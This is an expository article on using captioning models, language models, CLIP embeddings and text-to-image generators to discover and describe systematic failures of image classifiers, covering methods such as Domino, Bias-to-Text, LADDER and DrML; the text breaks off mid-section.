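# Finding systematic failures of vision models with language models and text-to-image generators

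## What a systematic failure is and which models are used to look for one

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture a label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of labelled test pictures it gets right, but high accuracy can hide a serious weakness on one kind of picture. The weakness is a systematic failure if people can describe that kind of picture in a few words. Since about 2022, researchers have searched for such failures using other AI models, in particular those that describe pictures in words and those that generate pictures from a written description.

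Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, examined a ResNet-50, a common type of neural network, trained to classify images on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The network almost never labelled pictures of flies as "bee". When the flies were sitting on flowers, it did so roughly 500 times as often, though still for fewer than one picture in a hundred. Wiles and colleagues attributed this to a spurious cue. Presumably the bees in the training photographs were often on flowers, so a flower raises the score for "bee" even though it isn't part of the insect.

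Here, the ResNet-50 is the *tested model*, and "flies on flowers" is a *slice* (or subgroup, in some papers), a group of images that share a describable property. An *attribute* is the property they share, such as the background, the weather or the viewpoint.

### The definition

Let $f$ be the tested model, $x$ an image, $y$ its true label and $z$ a description in words. Wiles and colleagues look for a $z$ such that

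$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid z, y)}\,[f(x) \neq y] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false, so its average over a set of images is an error rate. The left side is the error rate on images of flies that fit the description "on a flower", and the right side is the error rate on images of flies in general, called the *baseline failure rate*. A second version of the inequality replaces $f(x) \neq y$ with $f(x) = \bar{y}$, where $\bar{y}$ is one particular wrong label, such as "bee" when the model confuses flies with bees.

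The inequality compares two error rates but sets no minimum for either, so a slice whose error rate rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand satisfies it. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence use a stricter definition in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They require that the slice has a high probability of misclassification and that a large part of its images share a concept people recognise. Flies on flowers may not meet this standard, since the ResNet-50 still classified the great majority of them correctly. Which definition is better depends on the purpose, because the ratio shows what a network relies on, but deciding whether to put it in a car requires the error rate.

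*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, compares the error rate on images with the attribute to the rate on images of the same class without it, rather than to the rate on the whole class, and requires the first to be much larger. Both comparisons always show a difference in the same direction, but its size can vary. If a share $q$ of the class has the attribute, with error rate $e_1$, and the rest has error rate $e_0$, then the error rate of the whole class is $q e_1 + (1-q) e_0$, and the slice exceeds it by $(1-q)(e_1 - e_0)$. This is nearly the full difference $e_1 - e_0$ when the attribute is rare, but much less when it is common. For example, if half the class has the attribute and the error rates are 30% and 10%, the slice's error rate is 20 points above that of the rest of the class but only 10 points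 above the class average.

### Errors of other kinds

One image of a fly classified as a bee is weak evidence of a systematic failure. Both sides of the inequality are averages over many images, so the natural test is to get new images that fit the same description and see whether the errors recur. Metzen and colleagues generate several images for each description and take the median of the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. They prefer the median to the mean because a few faulty images could dominate a mean. Using several images this way also filters out an error caused by a peculiarity of one image.

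Pixel perturbations cause errors that recur reliably, but no description fits them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from an image $x$ that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x + r)$ was a wrong label of their choice. With barely visible changes, they made one well-known network label a series of varied photographs "ostrich". They describe such images as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around the original is unlikely to hit. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the classifier still got about half of them right under random noise that left them barely readable, but it got none right under far weaker tailored changes. By contrast, a systematic failure can be distinguished from the rest of the class in words, and ordinary sampling within the slice finds it. Images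 of flies on flowers, for example, occur without any optimisation.

Then there are images that people cannot settle either. Metzen and colleagues write $R_f(z)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of the tested model on slice $z$, and $R_{\mathcal{B}}(z)$ for the risk that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true probability of every label. This remainder is the *irreducible risk*. They rank slices by the difference:

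$$R(z) = R_f(z) - R_{\mathcal{B}}(z)$$

ImageNet shows why the subtraction matters. It has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) treat as equivalent in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. If a coin toss decided which of the two labels each photograph got, the best possible predictor would be wrong half the time, and a search that used only $R_f$ would report a severe failure on laptops. Images without a single correct label are common. When Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 validation images, they found that a third showed objects of more than one class and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

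Wrong labels look similar but are a separate problem, because a correct answer exists and the dataset records a different one. Volkov and colleagues estimated that about 12% of labels are wrong. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) had earlier found that 12.3% of labels were wrong among the wildlife images alone, mostly because annotators were inexperienced, and that more than half were wrong in one class of beetle. Errors concentrated in one class can easily be mistaken for a weakness of the tested model.

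Metzen and colleagues cannot measure the irreducible risk, because nobody knows the true label probabilities. Instead they choose classes and attributes so that every image should belong plainly to one class, and then treat $R_{\mathcal{B}}$ as zero. That seems safe for minivans and snowploughs and much less safe for two species of viper. (They also call $R_{\mathcal{B}}$ the "baseline risk", which invites confusion with the baseline failure rate. The irreducible risk belongs to an ideal predictor on the slice, the baseline failure rate to the tested model on the class.)

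### The four tools

A *captioning model* takes an image and describes it in text. Wiles and colleagues used Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, and gave it three sample images with short, plain captions so that it would write in the same style. For a misclassified image of a fly, the caption might mention the blurred background and the yellow flower. A person or another program can then use the caption to examine the error, but the caption may omit the detail that mattered or mention one that is not in the image.

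A *language model* takes text and returns text. It can suggest attributes worth varying, reword a description or condense a hundred captions into one. In 2022 Wiles and colleagues still shortened their captions by rule, first trying each sentence alone and then dropping adjectives, but they noted that a language model could do this instead. Current language models also accept images, so the distinction between them and models that process images has almost disappeared. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images and asked for five words on what they had in common, the most important first.

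A *joint embedding space* is a vector space that holds both images and texts. Most of the early work uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and one for texts, and training on captioned pictures moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The angle between two vectors then measures how well a text fits an image, although a roughly constant offset, called the modality gap, still separates image vectors from text vectors. Such a space can be used to group similar errors or to find photographs that fit a sentence. It can also serve as a classifier without further training, by comparing an image with the texts "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck" and choosing the closer one. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a newer model of this type, trained on 5.4 billion image–text pairs. Alblas and colleagues use one of its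 versions and note that, in all models of this type, the largest object tends to dominate the vector. They therefore subtract the average vector of the class, so that the result reflects more of the surroundings.

A *text-to-image diffusion model* produces pictures from a written prompt. It starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt. Wiles and colleagues used Google's Imagen, and Metzen and colleagues used the openly available Stable Diffusion, both since superseded. In the inequality, the generator stands in for $p(x \mid z, y)$, because nobody can sample at will from all possible photographs of flies on flowers, whereas a generator can make as many pictures of them as the budget allows. The substitution also distorts the right-hand side, where "flies in general" comes to mean flies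 as the generator tends to draw them.

### The common procedure

Most searches with these tools start with a *failure hypothesis*, a description of a slice on which the tested model might do badly. The hypothesis may come from captions of known errors, from a language model or from a *design domain*, a list of attributes and values fixed in advance. The searchers then generate images or retrieve photographs that fit the description, run the tested model on them and compare its error rate with the baseline failure rate. A higher error rate still needs checking, because the generator may have left out the described object, such as a fly, and even a real excess of errors on generated images might disappear on photographs. Wiles and colleagues repeated their tests with two other generators and with pictures from Google Image Search.

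Where a labelled dataset already exists, the order can change. Alblas and colleagues distinguish "slice-then-tag" methods, which cluster the images in an embedding space and then describe each cluster, from "tag-then-slice" methods, which first label every image with attributes from a fixed list. Recent work has also made the proposing and sampling more deliberate. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses the statistical design of experiments to generate a small, planned subset of all combinations of lighting, viewpoint and similar factors. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent by trial and error to ask questions that a model will answer wrongly. People are still part of the procedure, and Alblas and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet justify full automation.

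### Why the search runs through language

The simplest reason is that test sets contain too few pictures. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if one in a hundred fly photographs has some attribute, the expected number in the validation set is 0.5. Metzen and colleagues add that photographs rarely come with a record of their attributes, so even the few relevant ones are hard to find. A kind of image that is rare in the test set was probably rare in training too, which makes errors on it more likely. *GH-ESD* (2025), a later paper whose method starts from hypotheses, likewise argues that purely statistical analysis of a dataset may miss failures that the dataset underrepresents. By contrast, a description such as "an orange minivan in a snowy forest" can be written whether or not anyone has photographed one.

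A description can also be tested and challenged in ways that other diagnoses cannot. Heat maps, a popular alternative, colour the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction, but as Alblas and colleagues observe, someone then has to look through many of them and work out what they have in common. With a description, a researcher can delete "yellow" from "yellow flower", generate new images and see whether the errors persist. The researcher can also test another model with the same description, or give it to an engineer who has never seen the images.

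The search finds only failures that can be described in words. Metzen and colleagues call this the "language bottleneck" and give the example of images that share a geometric layout, which is easy to see but hard to convey in a prompt. Wiles and colleagues show a generated crayfish that the ResNet-50 labelled as a chain-link fence. They found the reason obvious from the image, but the caption, which described the animal's colour and antennae, left it out, and they saw no short way to put it into words themselves. A better captioner might notice the reason but would not solve the problem of putting it briefly. Metzen and colleagues suggest giving the generator a sketch of the layout instead of text, or letting it learn a new "word" from sample images, but either approach gives up some of the readability that made language attractive.

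### How the approach arose

The work of Szegedy and colleagues led to a large literature on adversarial examples, most of it about tiny changes to pixels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to that literature's security claims in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes invisible, and set out broader rules. Under one of them, "content-constrained input", the attacker may submit any picture that shows, say, a cat. A search for systematic failures allows much the same freedom, but it needs no attacker and also requires a description of the failure.

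Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected difficult photographs by hand. Their paper, *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 images and discarded those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, which left 8,925. A second filter limited how often any one confusion could appear and cut these to 1,452, from which they chose 80 by eye. Graduate students spent several months on this work. The original ImageNet test set was too small a source, because the first filter would have removed every image in some classes. A classifier of the time scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, compared with an estimated 90% for people. After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues could also name some causes of the errors, such as snow that led classifiers to answer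 "shovel", but the dataset does not record these observations.

A fixed collection also becomes less useful as models improve. By 2025 the largest model in *Perception Encoder* reached 92.6% on ImageNet-A, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 images carry a wrong label, so little is left to find in it. Newer models may still have systematic failures elsewhere, because the photographs in ImageNet-A are ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Wiles and colleagues ran their captioning model over all of ImageNet-A and used the captions as failure hypotheses, from which a generator could make new images for whichever model they wanted to test.

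## Starting from errors in a labelled dataset and describing them in words

Testing a classifier on labelled photographs produces a list of its mistakes. Researchers can draw failure hypotheses from this list without guessing where the model is weak. As with ImageNet-A, each entry contains only an image, a true label and a wrong prediction, so several methods have been developed to describe the errors in words. They use a *validation set*, labelled images kept out of training, because a large network often gets nearly all its training images right, leaving few errors to study.

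### Clusters first, phrases second

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group the images before they look for words. They start from each image's true label $y_i$ and the tested model's prediction $\hat y_i$, and convert the image to its CLIP vector $z_i$. Ordinary clustering of these vectors would gather similar pictures whether or not the tested model got them right. Adding each image's loss as one more coordinate often failed too, probably because the other coordinates drowned it out. So they fit a mixture model, which treats every image as if it came from one of $\bar k$ hidden slices. Each slice $S_j$ has its own normal distribution of CLIP vectors, its own mix of true labels $p_j$ and its own mix of predictions $\hat p_j$. The fitting procedure looks for the parameters that maximise

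$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight labels and predictions get relative to appearance. If $\gamma$ is low, the images in a slice look alike, but the tested model may do well on them. If it is high, the images share a type of error but may have nothing visible in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma=10$ and advise lowering it when the slices make no sense.

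They fit 25 slices, many of which contain mostly correct predictions, and keep those with the largest value of $\sum_c|\hat p_{j,c}-p_{j,c}|$, where $c$ runs over the classes. If 90% of a slice's labels are "fly" and 10% "bee", but the predictions are 40% "fly" and 60% "bee", the sum is 1. If half of a slice is flies taken for bees and the other half is bees taken for flies, the labels and the predictions are both split evenly between the two classes, so the sum is zero even though every prediction is wrong. Such slices are unlikely because the fitting starts from groups in which almost all images share one true label and one prediction.

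To find a phrase, Eyuboglu and colleagues average the CLIP vectors in the slice and subtract the average for its most common class. From a prepared list they then take the phrase whose text vector $t$ gives the largest value of

$$t^{\top}(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

The subtraction removes what all flies have in common, so "fly" should not be chosen as the description. For ImageNet, each candidate phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia, so the method could not produce a phrase such as "white cat on grass". For celebrity portraits, a language model filled the blanks in thirty templates, and for chest X-rays the phrases came from physicians' reports. The method recovered 36% of the slices that the researchers had planted.

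### A boundary between right and wrong

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, do without clusters. For each class they set $c_i=+1$ if the tested model got image $i$ right and $c_i=-1$ if it got it wrong, and then fit a flat boundary between the two groups in CLIP's space. This is a linear support vector machine, which minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-c_i(w^{\top}z_i+b)\bigr)$$

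The first term favours a wide margin around the boundary. The second penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. The *decision value* $h(z)=w^{\top}z+b$ is most negative for the images that most resemble the errors. The vector $w$ points from the errors towards the correct cases.

A flat boundary can separate the errors only if they have something fairly simple in common, so its accuracy on held-out images indicates whether there is a pattern at all. The mixture model returns its top slices whether or not there is one. To check that the boundary's accuracy is informative, Jain and colleagues trained age classifiers on celebrity portraits with a planted correlation between age and gender, so that old people were more often men and young people more often women. The boundary's accuracy rose as they strengthened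 the correlation.

For the description, they take the vector $r$ of a plain caption such as "a photo of a cat" and the vector $c$ of a more specific one, and compute the direction that the extra words add:

$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

The caption with the most negative $h(\hat c)$ describes the hard images, and the one with the most positive $h(\hat c)$ describes the easy ones. For cats in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the hard caption was "a photo of a white cat on the grass". The method could choose only from 99 candidate captions, built from templates that combined nine colour options with eleven settings, so it would miss a better description outside that set. In a test with known answers, Jain and colleagues took twenty broad classes, each with five subclasses, and removed three quarters of the images in one subclass of each from the training data,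 such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption naming that subclass ranked first for 80% of the classes, compared with 20% expected by chance.

A caption can serve directly as a prompt for a text-to-image generator. Jain and colleagues also tried a route that skips the words, using a generator that accepts CLIP vectors. They scale $r$ and $w$ to length 1 and rotate $r$ part of the way towards $-w$, the side of the errors:

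$$z(\alpha)=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,r+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,(-w)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and $-w$, and $\alpha$ was usually 0.1, or a tenth of the way between them. For cats, the generator again produced white cats on grass. With 100 images per class, the tested model did worst on images generated from vectors rotated towards the errors and best on those from vectors rotated the other way. This method requires no ready-made caption, but someone still has to look at the pictures and say what they share. It also doesn't work with Stable Diffusion, because that model takes its input from an earlier stage of CLIP's text network.

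A single boundary gives only one direction $w$ per class, so if a model fails on cats in snow and also on cats in the dark, $w$ blends the two patterns. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that Domino more easily separates several failures within one class.

Both methods describe errors in CLIP's space rather than the tested model's. Jain and colleagues tried the tested model's internal vectors, but the model had fitted its training images perfectly, so the boundary classed all of them as correct. Eyuboglu and colleagues also got worse results with internal vectors, though the difference was much smaller where the model relied on a spurious cue. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects to using an outside model, because it has no connection to how the tested model reached its answer and may suggest a wrong explanation. It instead searches inside a concept-bottleneck model, a network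 that first scores named concepts and then computes the label from those scores. The description then refers to quantities used in the decision, but the method only works for classifiers built this way.

### Starting from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, reverse the order in a method they call Bias-to-Text. A captioning model describes every misclassified image of a class, and a standard keyword program extracts the words that stand out. Many of these words merely describe the class, so Kim and colleagues score each keyword $a$ by how much better it fits the wrong cases than the right ones:

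$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}(a,\mathcal D_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,\mathcal D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity in CLIP between the word and the images in the set. Since both terms use the same word vector $t$, the score equals $t^{\top}(\bar z_{\text{wrong}}-\bar z_{\text{correct}})$. This is the same form as Domino's phrase score, with the wrong and correct cases in place of the slice and the class. The modality gap does not change how either score ranks phrases, because a constant offset in the image vectors cancels in the subtraction and a constant offset in the text vectors adds the same amount to every phrase's score.

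Kim and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Among misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored about zero. These scores must be scaled up, since two cosines differ by at most 2. In ImageNet, they found that ants with the keyword "flower" tended to be classified as "bee", much as Wiles and colleagues had found with flies, although the classifier here was CLIP itself. No one had to list "bamboo" beforehand, but the captioner had to mention it. All five captioners they compared yielded the keywords "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one yielded "lake".

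### From ten errors to a phrase

Suppose a validation set contains 50 photographs of flies, and the tested model labels 40 correctly and 10 as "bee". A captioner describes all 50, and someone counts how often each word appears in the captions.

| Word in caption | Among 10 errors | Among 40 correct | Difference in share | Error rate with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fly | 9 | 38 | −5 points | 19% |
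| close-up | 6 | 24 | 0 points | 20% |
| flower | 7 | 6 | +55 points | 54% |
| yellow | 4 | 2 | +35 points | 67% |
| bee | 1 | 0 | +10 points | 100% |

"Fly" is the most frequent word among the errors and "close-up" is in most of their captions, but both are about as common among the correct cases. The difference in a word's share between errors and correct cases, used here in place of the CLIP score, is largest for "flower". The error rate favours "yellow" and "bee", but "yellow" appears in only six photographs and "bee" in one. If "yellow" always refers to the flower, the model fails on 4 of 6 photographs with yellow flowers and 3 of 7 with other flowers, which are too few to tell whether the colour matters. The failure hypothesis is therefore "a fly on a flower", and "a fly on a yellow flower" is worth testing separately.

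The same ten errors were used both to find the phrase and to measure it, which favours wording that did well by luck. The 54% is therefore not yet an estimate of how often the model fails on flies on flowers. The phrase still has to be tested on new images, with plain "a fly" as the comparison.

### Attributes and hypotheses from language models

Captions mention whatever the captioner notices, so one photograph's caption may mention the weather and the next may not. HiBug, a tag-then-slice method, avoids this by using a fixed set of attributes that a language model proposes. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) found that the attributes proposed in such work mostly described the main object, for instance its colour, and neglected the background. In HiBug's successor, *HiBug2*, they ask for attributes of the object, the background and the whole image. They also show a multimodal model pairs of images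 from the dataset and ask what distinguishes them. For classifiers, they ask which attributes could make two similar classes hard to tell apart.

Combining attributes soon produces too many slices to check one by one. With 20 attributes of four values each, there are 80 slices with one attribute, 3,040 with two and 72,960 with three. Chen and colleagues shorten the search by using the fact that adding a condition can never make a slice larger. If only eight photographs show a minivan at night, no more than eight can show a minivan at night in snow. They therefore drop every slice with fewer than ten images, along with every slice that adds conditions to it. This made the search 510 times as fast as checking every combination. They cannot rule out slices by error rate in the same way, because it can rise or fall when a condition is added. Instead, they compare error rates afterwards and remove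 slices on which the model does better than on the broader slice they came from. They report about 500 error slices for CLIP as an image classifier.

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, object that HiBug's language model makes its suggestions without any text about the data, which leads to superficial keywords. They give it evidence first. A learned mapping $\pi$ carries the tested model's internal vector $\Phi(x)$ into the joint embedding space, where they compute, for one class,

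$$\Delta=\mathbb E\,[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid f(x)=y]-\mathbb E\,[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid f(x)\neq y]$$

They retrieve the sentences that best match $\Delta$ from a collection of captions or radiology reports, taking 200 for ordinary photographs and 100 for medical images. They subtract in the opposite order to Kim and colleagues, so the sentences describe what is present in the correct cases and missing from the errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is given these sentences but no images. It proposes attributes on which the classifier may depend and writes test sentences for each. The images that match the test sentences poorly count as an error slice if their error rate is at least 10% above that of the class.

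On chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, this procedure linked the classifier's errors to chest tubes, the drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier was right on about 98% of patients with a tube and 31% of those without, so it had largely learned to recognise patients already under treatment. This shortcut was already known, so finding it was a check on the method rather than a discovery. In a synthetic dataset where one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, the language model identified this arrangement from the captions, which single keywords could not have expressed. Ghosh and colleagues also gave it patient records in place of captions and found a 19.5-point accuracy gap on mammograms between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. They report that the language model cost about $28 in total.

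Later work extends the idea to models that locate objects in a scene, where an error may involve one small object that a caption of the whole image may not mention. *GH-ESD* forms hypotheses about errors by combining a language model's general expectations with descriptions of individual image regions. A vision-language model then matches each hypothesis to particular regions. Its test set, GESD, contains error slices that experts marked by hand among real failures of several object detectors and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel.

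### What each method needs

All these methods need labelled images, since otherwise nobody knows which predictions are wrong. They differ in their other requirements.

| Method | Access to the tested model | Source of the words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | Predictions | Prepared list of phrases | Several slices, each with a phrase |
| Failure directions (Jain and colleagues) | Predictions | Caption templates | One direction per class, with captions or images |
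| Bias-to-Text (Kim and colleagues) | Predictions | Captioning model | Ranked keywords per class |
| HiBug2 (Chen and colleagues) | Predictions | Attributes from a multimodal model | Combinations of attribute values |
| LADDER (Ghosh and colleagues) | Internal vectors | Captions, reports or records | Attributes whose absence goes with errors |

*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three methods as needing no candidate attributes. That is true of Bias-to-Text, but the other two can only return phrases from a list that a person or program has supplied. More access to the tested model can help. FACTS retrains the model to exaggerate its reliance on spurious cues before looking for clusters, which is impossible for someone who can only send images to a finished model and read its answers. In a comparison that Jiang and colleagues reproduce,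 62% of FACTS's top ten images on one dataset belonged to the planted slice, against 27% for Domino.

A phrase from Domino or a keyword from Bias-to-Text fits easily into a prompt for an image generator. LADDER's hypotheses concern features missing from the images, so a person first has to turn "depends on chest tubes" into a description of X-rays without chest tubes.

### Phrases that fit without explaining

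The phrase may describe the images accurately but be unrelated to why the model fails. Domino takes errors into account when it groups images into slices, but it chooses the phrase using only the slice's average vector, which also includes correctly classified images. When Jain and colleagues ran Domino on their age classifier, its top phrases for one slice included "a photo of carole lombard", a film actress of the 1930s, and "a photo of her debut album". The slice did consist of women, a hard group for the classifier, but few readers would guess that from the phrases. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, list poor descriptions and incoherent groups as the common faults of methods that cluster first. Chen and colleagues quote "a photo of skiing at sandal" from earlier research as an example of a poor description.

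Some of Jain and colleagues' captions help diagnose a failure but are useless as prompts for generating more examples of it. For portraits labelled "old", the three captions most aligned with the errors all began "a photo of a young woman". These captions are informative because old women were the hard group, and the classifier mistook many of them for young. But a generator given the same captions would draw young women, for whom "young" is the correct answer.

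Even an accurate description of the errors may name something that only occurs alongside their cause. Among chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, Jain and colleagues found that the images flagged as hard looked blurrier and darker. Many were taken from front to back, as were 38% of the images in the class but 55% of the errors. Back-to-front X-rays are clearer, but the patient has to be able to stand. "Blurry", "taken from front to back" and "too ill to stand" therefore describe much the same images, and it is hard to tell from the validation set alone which of them misled the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues report 97.3% accuracy on flying waterbirds and 68.6% on other waterbirds. Flight itself may matter, but the known cue in that dataset is water, and pictures that match sentences about flying may simply show more water.

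The scores cannot show whether a keyword names the cause of the errors or only something that accompanies it. Kim and colleagues found that a keyword's score and the tested model's accuracy on matching images correlated at −0.95 for waterbirds, so high-scoring words do mark images on which the model does badly. But any word that accompanies the cause would also mark such images, and CLIP was used both to compute the scores and to select the matching images. A fluent hypothesis from a language model is just as open to this error, and its plausibility may make people less inclined to check it.

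Sometimes the phrase shows that the model was right and the label was wrong. One of Kim and colleagues' keywords for misclassified flies was "bee", and the photographs did show bees. The single "bee" in the invented example could be another wrong label or a captioner's mistake, and we would have to look at the photograph to know which.

### Failures with no examples in the dataset

Jiang and colleagues' main objection to methods that start from misclassified images is that they can't find errors that the dataset gave the model no chance to make. Chen and colleagues' rule that an attribute must occur in at least ten images makes this problem worse. If applied within one ImageNet class of 50 validation images, the rule discards every attribute that occurs in less than a fifth of them.

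The successful demonstrations used easier conditions than this. Jain and colleagues mainly used a validation set with equal numbers of old women, old men, young women and young men. A developer who did not yet suspect that gender mattered would have no reason to assemble such a set. They also recovered the pattern from a validation set with the same imbalance as the training data, but a fifth of its portraits still came from the two hard groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give a false sense of security when a model fails on slices the tool did not recover.

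Chen and colleagues try to find failures beyond the validation set by replacing attribute values in the slices they have found to predict other slices on which the model may fail. The largest drop in their classifiers' performance on these predicted slices was 64.6%. Measuring it required images of the predicted slices from outside the validation set.

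## Testing a classifier with text alone

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, a method that tests one kind of classifier with sentences instead of extra images. The tested model consists of CLIP's image network, which is left unchanged, and a small classifier trained on the vectors that network produces. CLIP's text network produces vectors in the same 512-dimensional space, so the small classifier can take a sentence's vector in place of a photograph's. To test it on flies on flowers, a researcher encodes "a photo of a fly on a flower", feeds in the vector and reads off the probability of "fly". Its developers estimate that generating pictures for the same test would take thousands of times more computation.

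The small classifier was trained only on photographs, so it isn't obvious that it should work on text. CLIP doesn't give a photograph and its caption the same vector. Its training only rewards placing a photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even when the two are some distance apart.

### Why the modality gap may not matter

Let $x$ be the vector of an image and $y$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The modality gap of the pair is

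$$g = x - y$$

The classifier gives the photograph and the caption the same answer if adding $g$ to its input does not change its output. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens for a linear classifier under three conditions. The gap must be the same vector $g$ for every pair. It must be orthogonal to the differences between images, so that $g^{\top}x$ is the same for every image and the gap direction carries no information about content. The image vectors must average zero in all directions orthogonal to $g$.

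The classifier is a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per class. Its target for class $c$ is $\tilde e_c$, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, minus the average of such vectors over the dataset. Training minimises a squared error plus a penalty on large weights, with $\lambda>0$:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Wx-\tilde e_c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

By the second condition, every image vector has the form $x=x_\perp+\tau g$, where $x_\perp$ is orthogonal to $g$ and $\tau$ is the same for all images. Inserting this gives

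$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Wx_\perp-\tilde e_c\rVert^2+\tau^2\lVert Wg\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The cross term is zero because $x_\perp$ and $\tilde e_c$ both average to zero. The first term depends only on how $W$ acts on directions orthogonal to $g$. Any weight along $g` therefore leaves the first term unchanged and increases the penalty, so the best $W$ has $Wg=0$. Therefore, $Wx=W(y+g)=Wy$.

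A space with three coordinates is enough to see this. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and the third is 1 for every photograph and −1 for every sentence. (Dividing each vector by $\sqrt3$ would give it length 1.) The gap is $g=(0,0,2)$. If the four combinations of bird and background are equally common among the training photographs and the target is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, weights $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ have an average squared error of

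$$(w_1-1)^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$$

With a light penalty, the best weights are very close to $(1,0,0)$. But if the classifier can also add a constant to its score and nothing penalises large weights, then the weights $(1,0,1)$ with a constant of −1 are just as good on photographs, because the third weight and the constant cancel. On sentences they don't cancel, and this classifier labels every sentence "landbird".

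| Input | Vector | Score with weights (1, 0, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0, 1) and constant −1 | Vector minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a waterbird on water | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Sentence describing it | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Photograph of a landbird on land | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 0) |
| Sentence describing it | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −3 | (−1, −1, 0) |

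The last column shows a simple fix proposed by Zhang and colleagues. They subtract the average image vector from every image vector before training, and the average text vector from every text vector before testing. In the example, the averages are $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$. After subtraction, the photograph and the sentence have the same vector, so any classifier, linear or not, gives them the same output.

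The repair assumes that the photographs and the sentences have the same mix of content. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, 74% of the photographs in the Waterbirds training data have a land background, which would make their second coordinate average −0.48. For a list of test sentences split evenly between land and water backgrounds, the average is 0. Subtracting each set's average from that set would then leave every sentence 0.48 closer to "land" than the matching photograph.

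### How closely real vectors fit the conditions

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. The second condition held well, since the cosine between the gap and an image's deviation from the average image was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The first condition held only for averages. When they averaged the gap within each class, its cosine with the overall gap was 0.94, but for single pairs it was 0.70. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports a gap that is nearly the same for all pairs. In the earlier COCO data, the gap's length was nearly the same for all pairs (1.18, give or take 0.03), but its direction varied.

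In a follow-up, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, therefore split the gap into two parts:

$$x-y=c_\perp+\varepsilon$$

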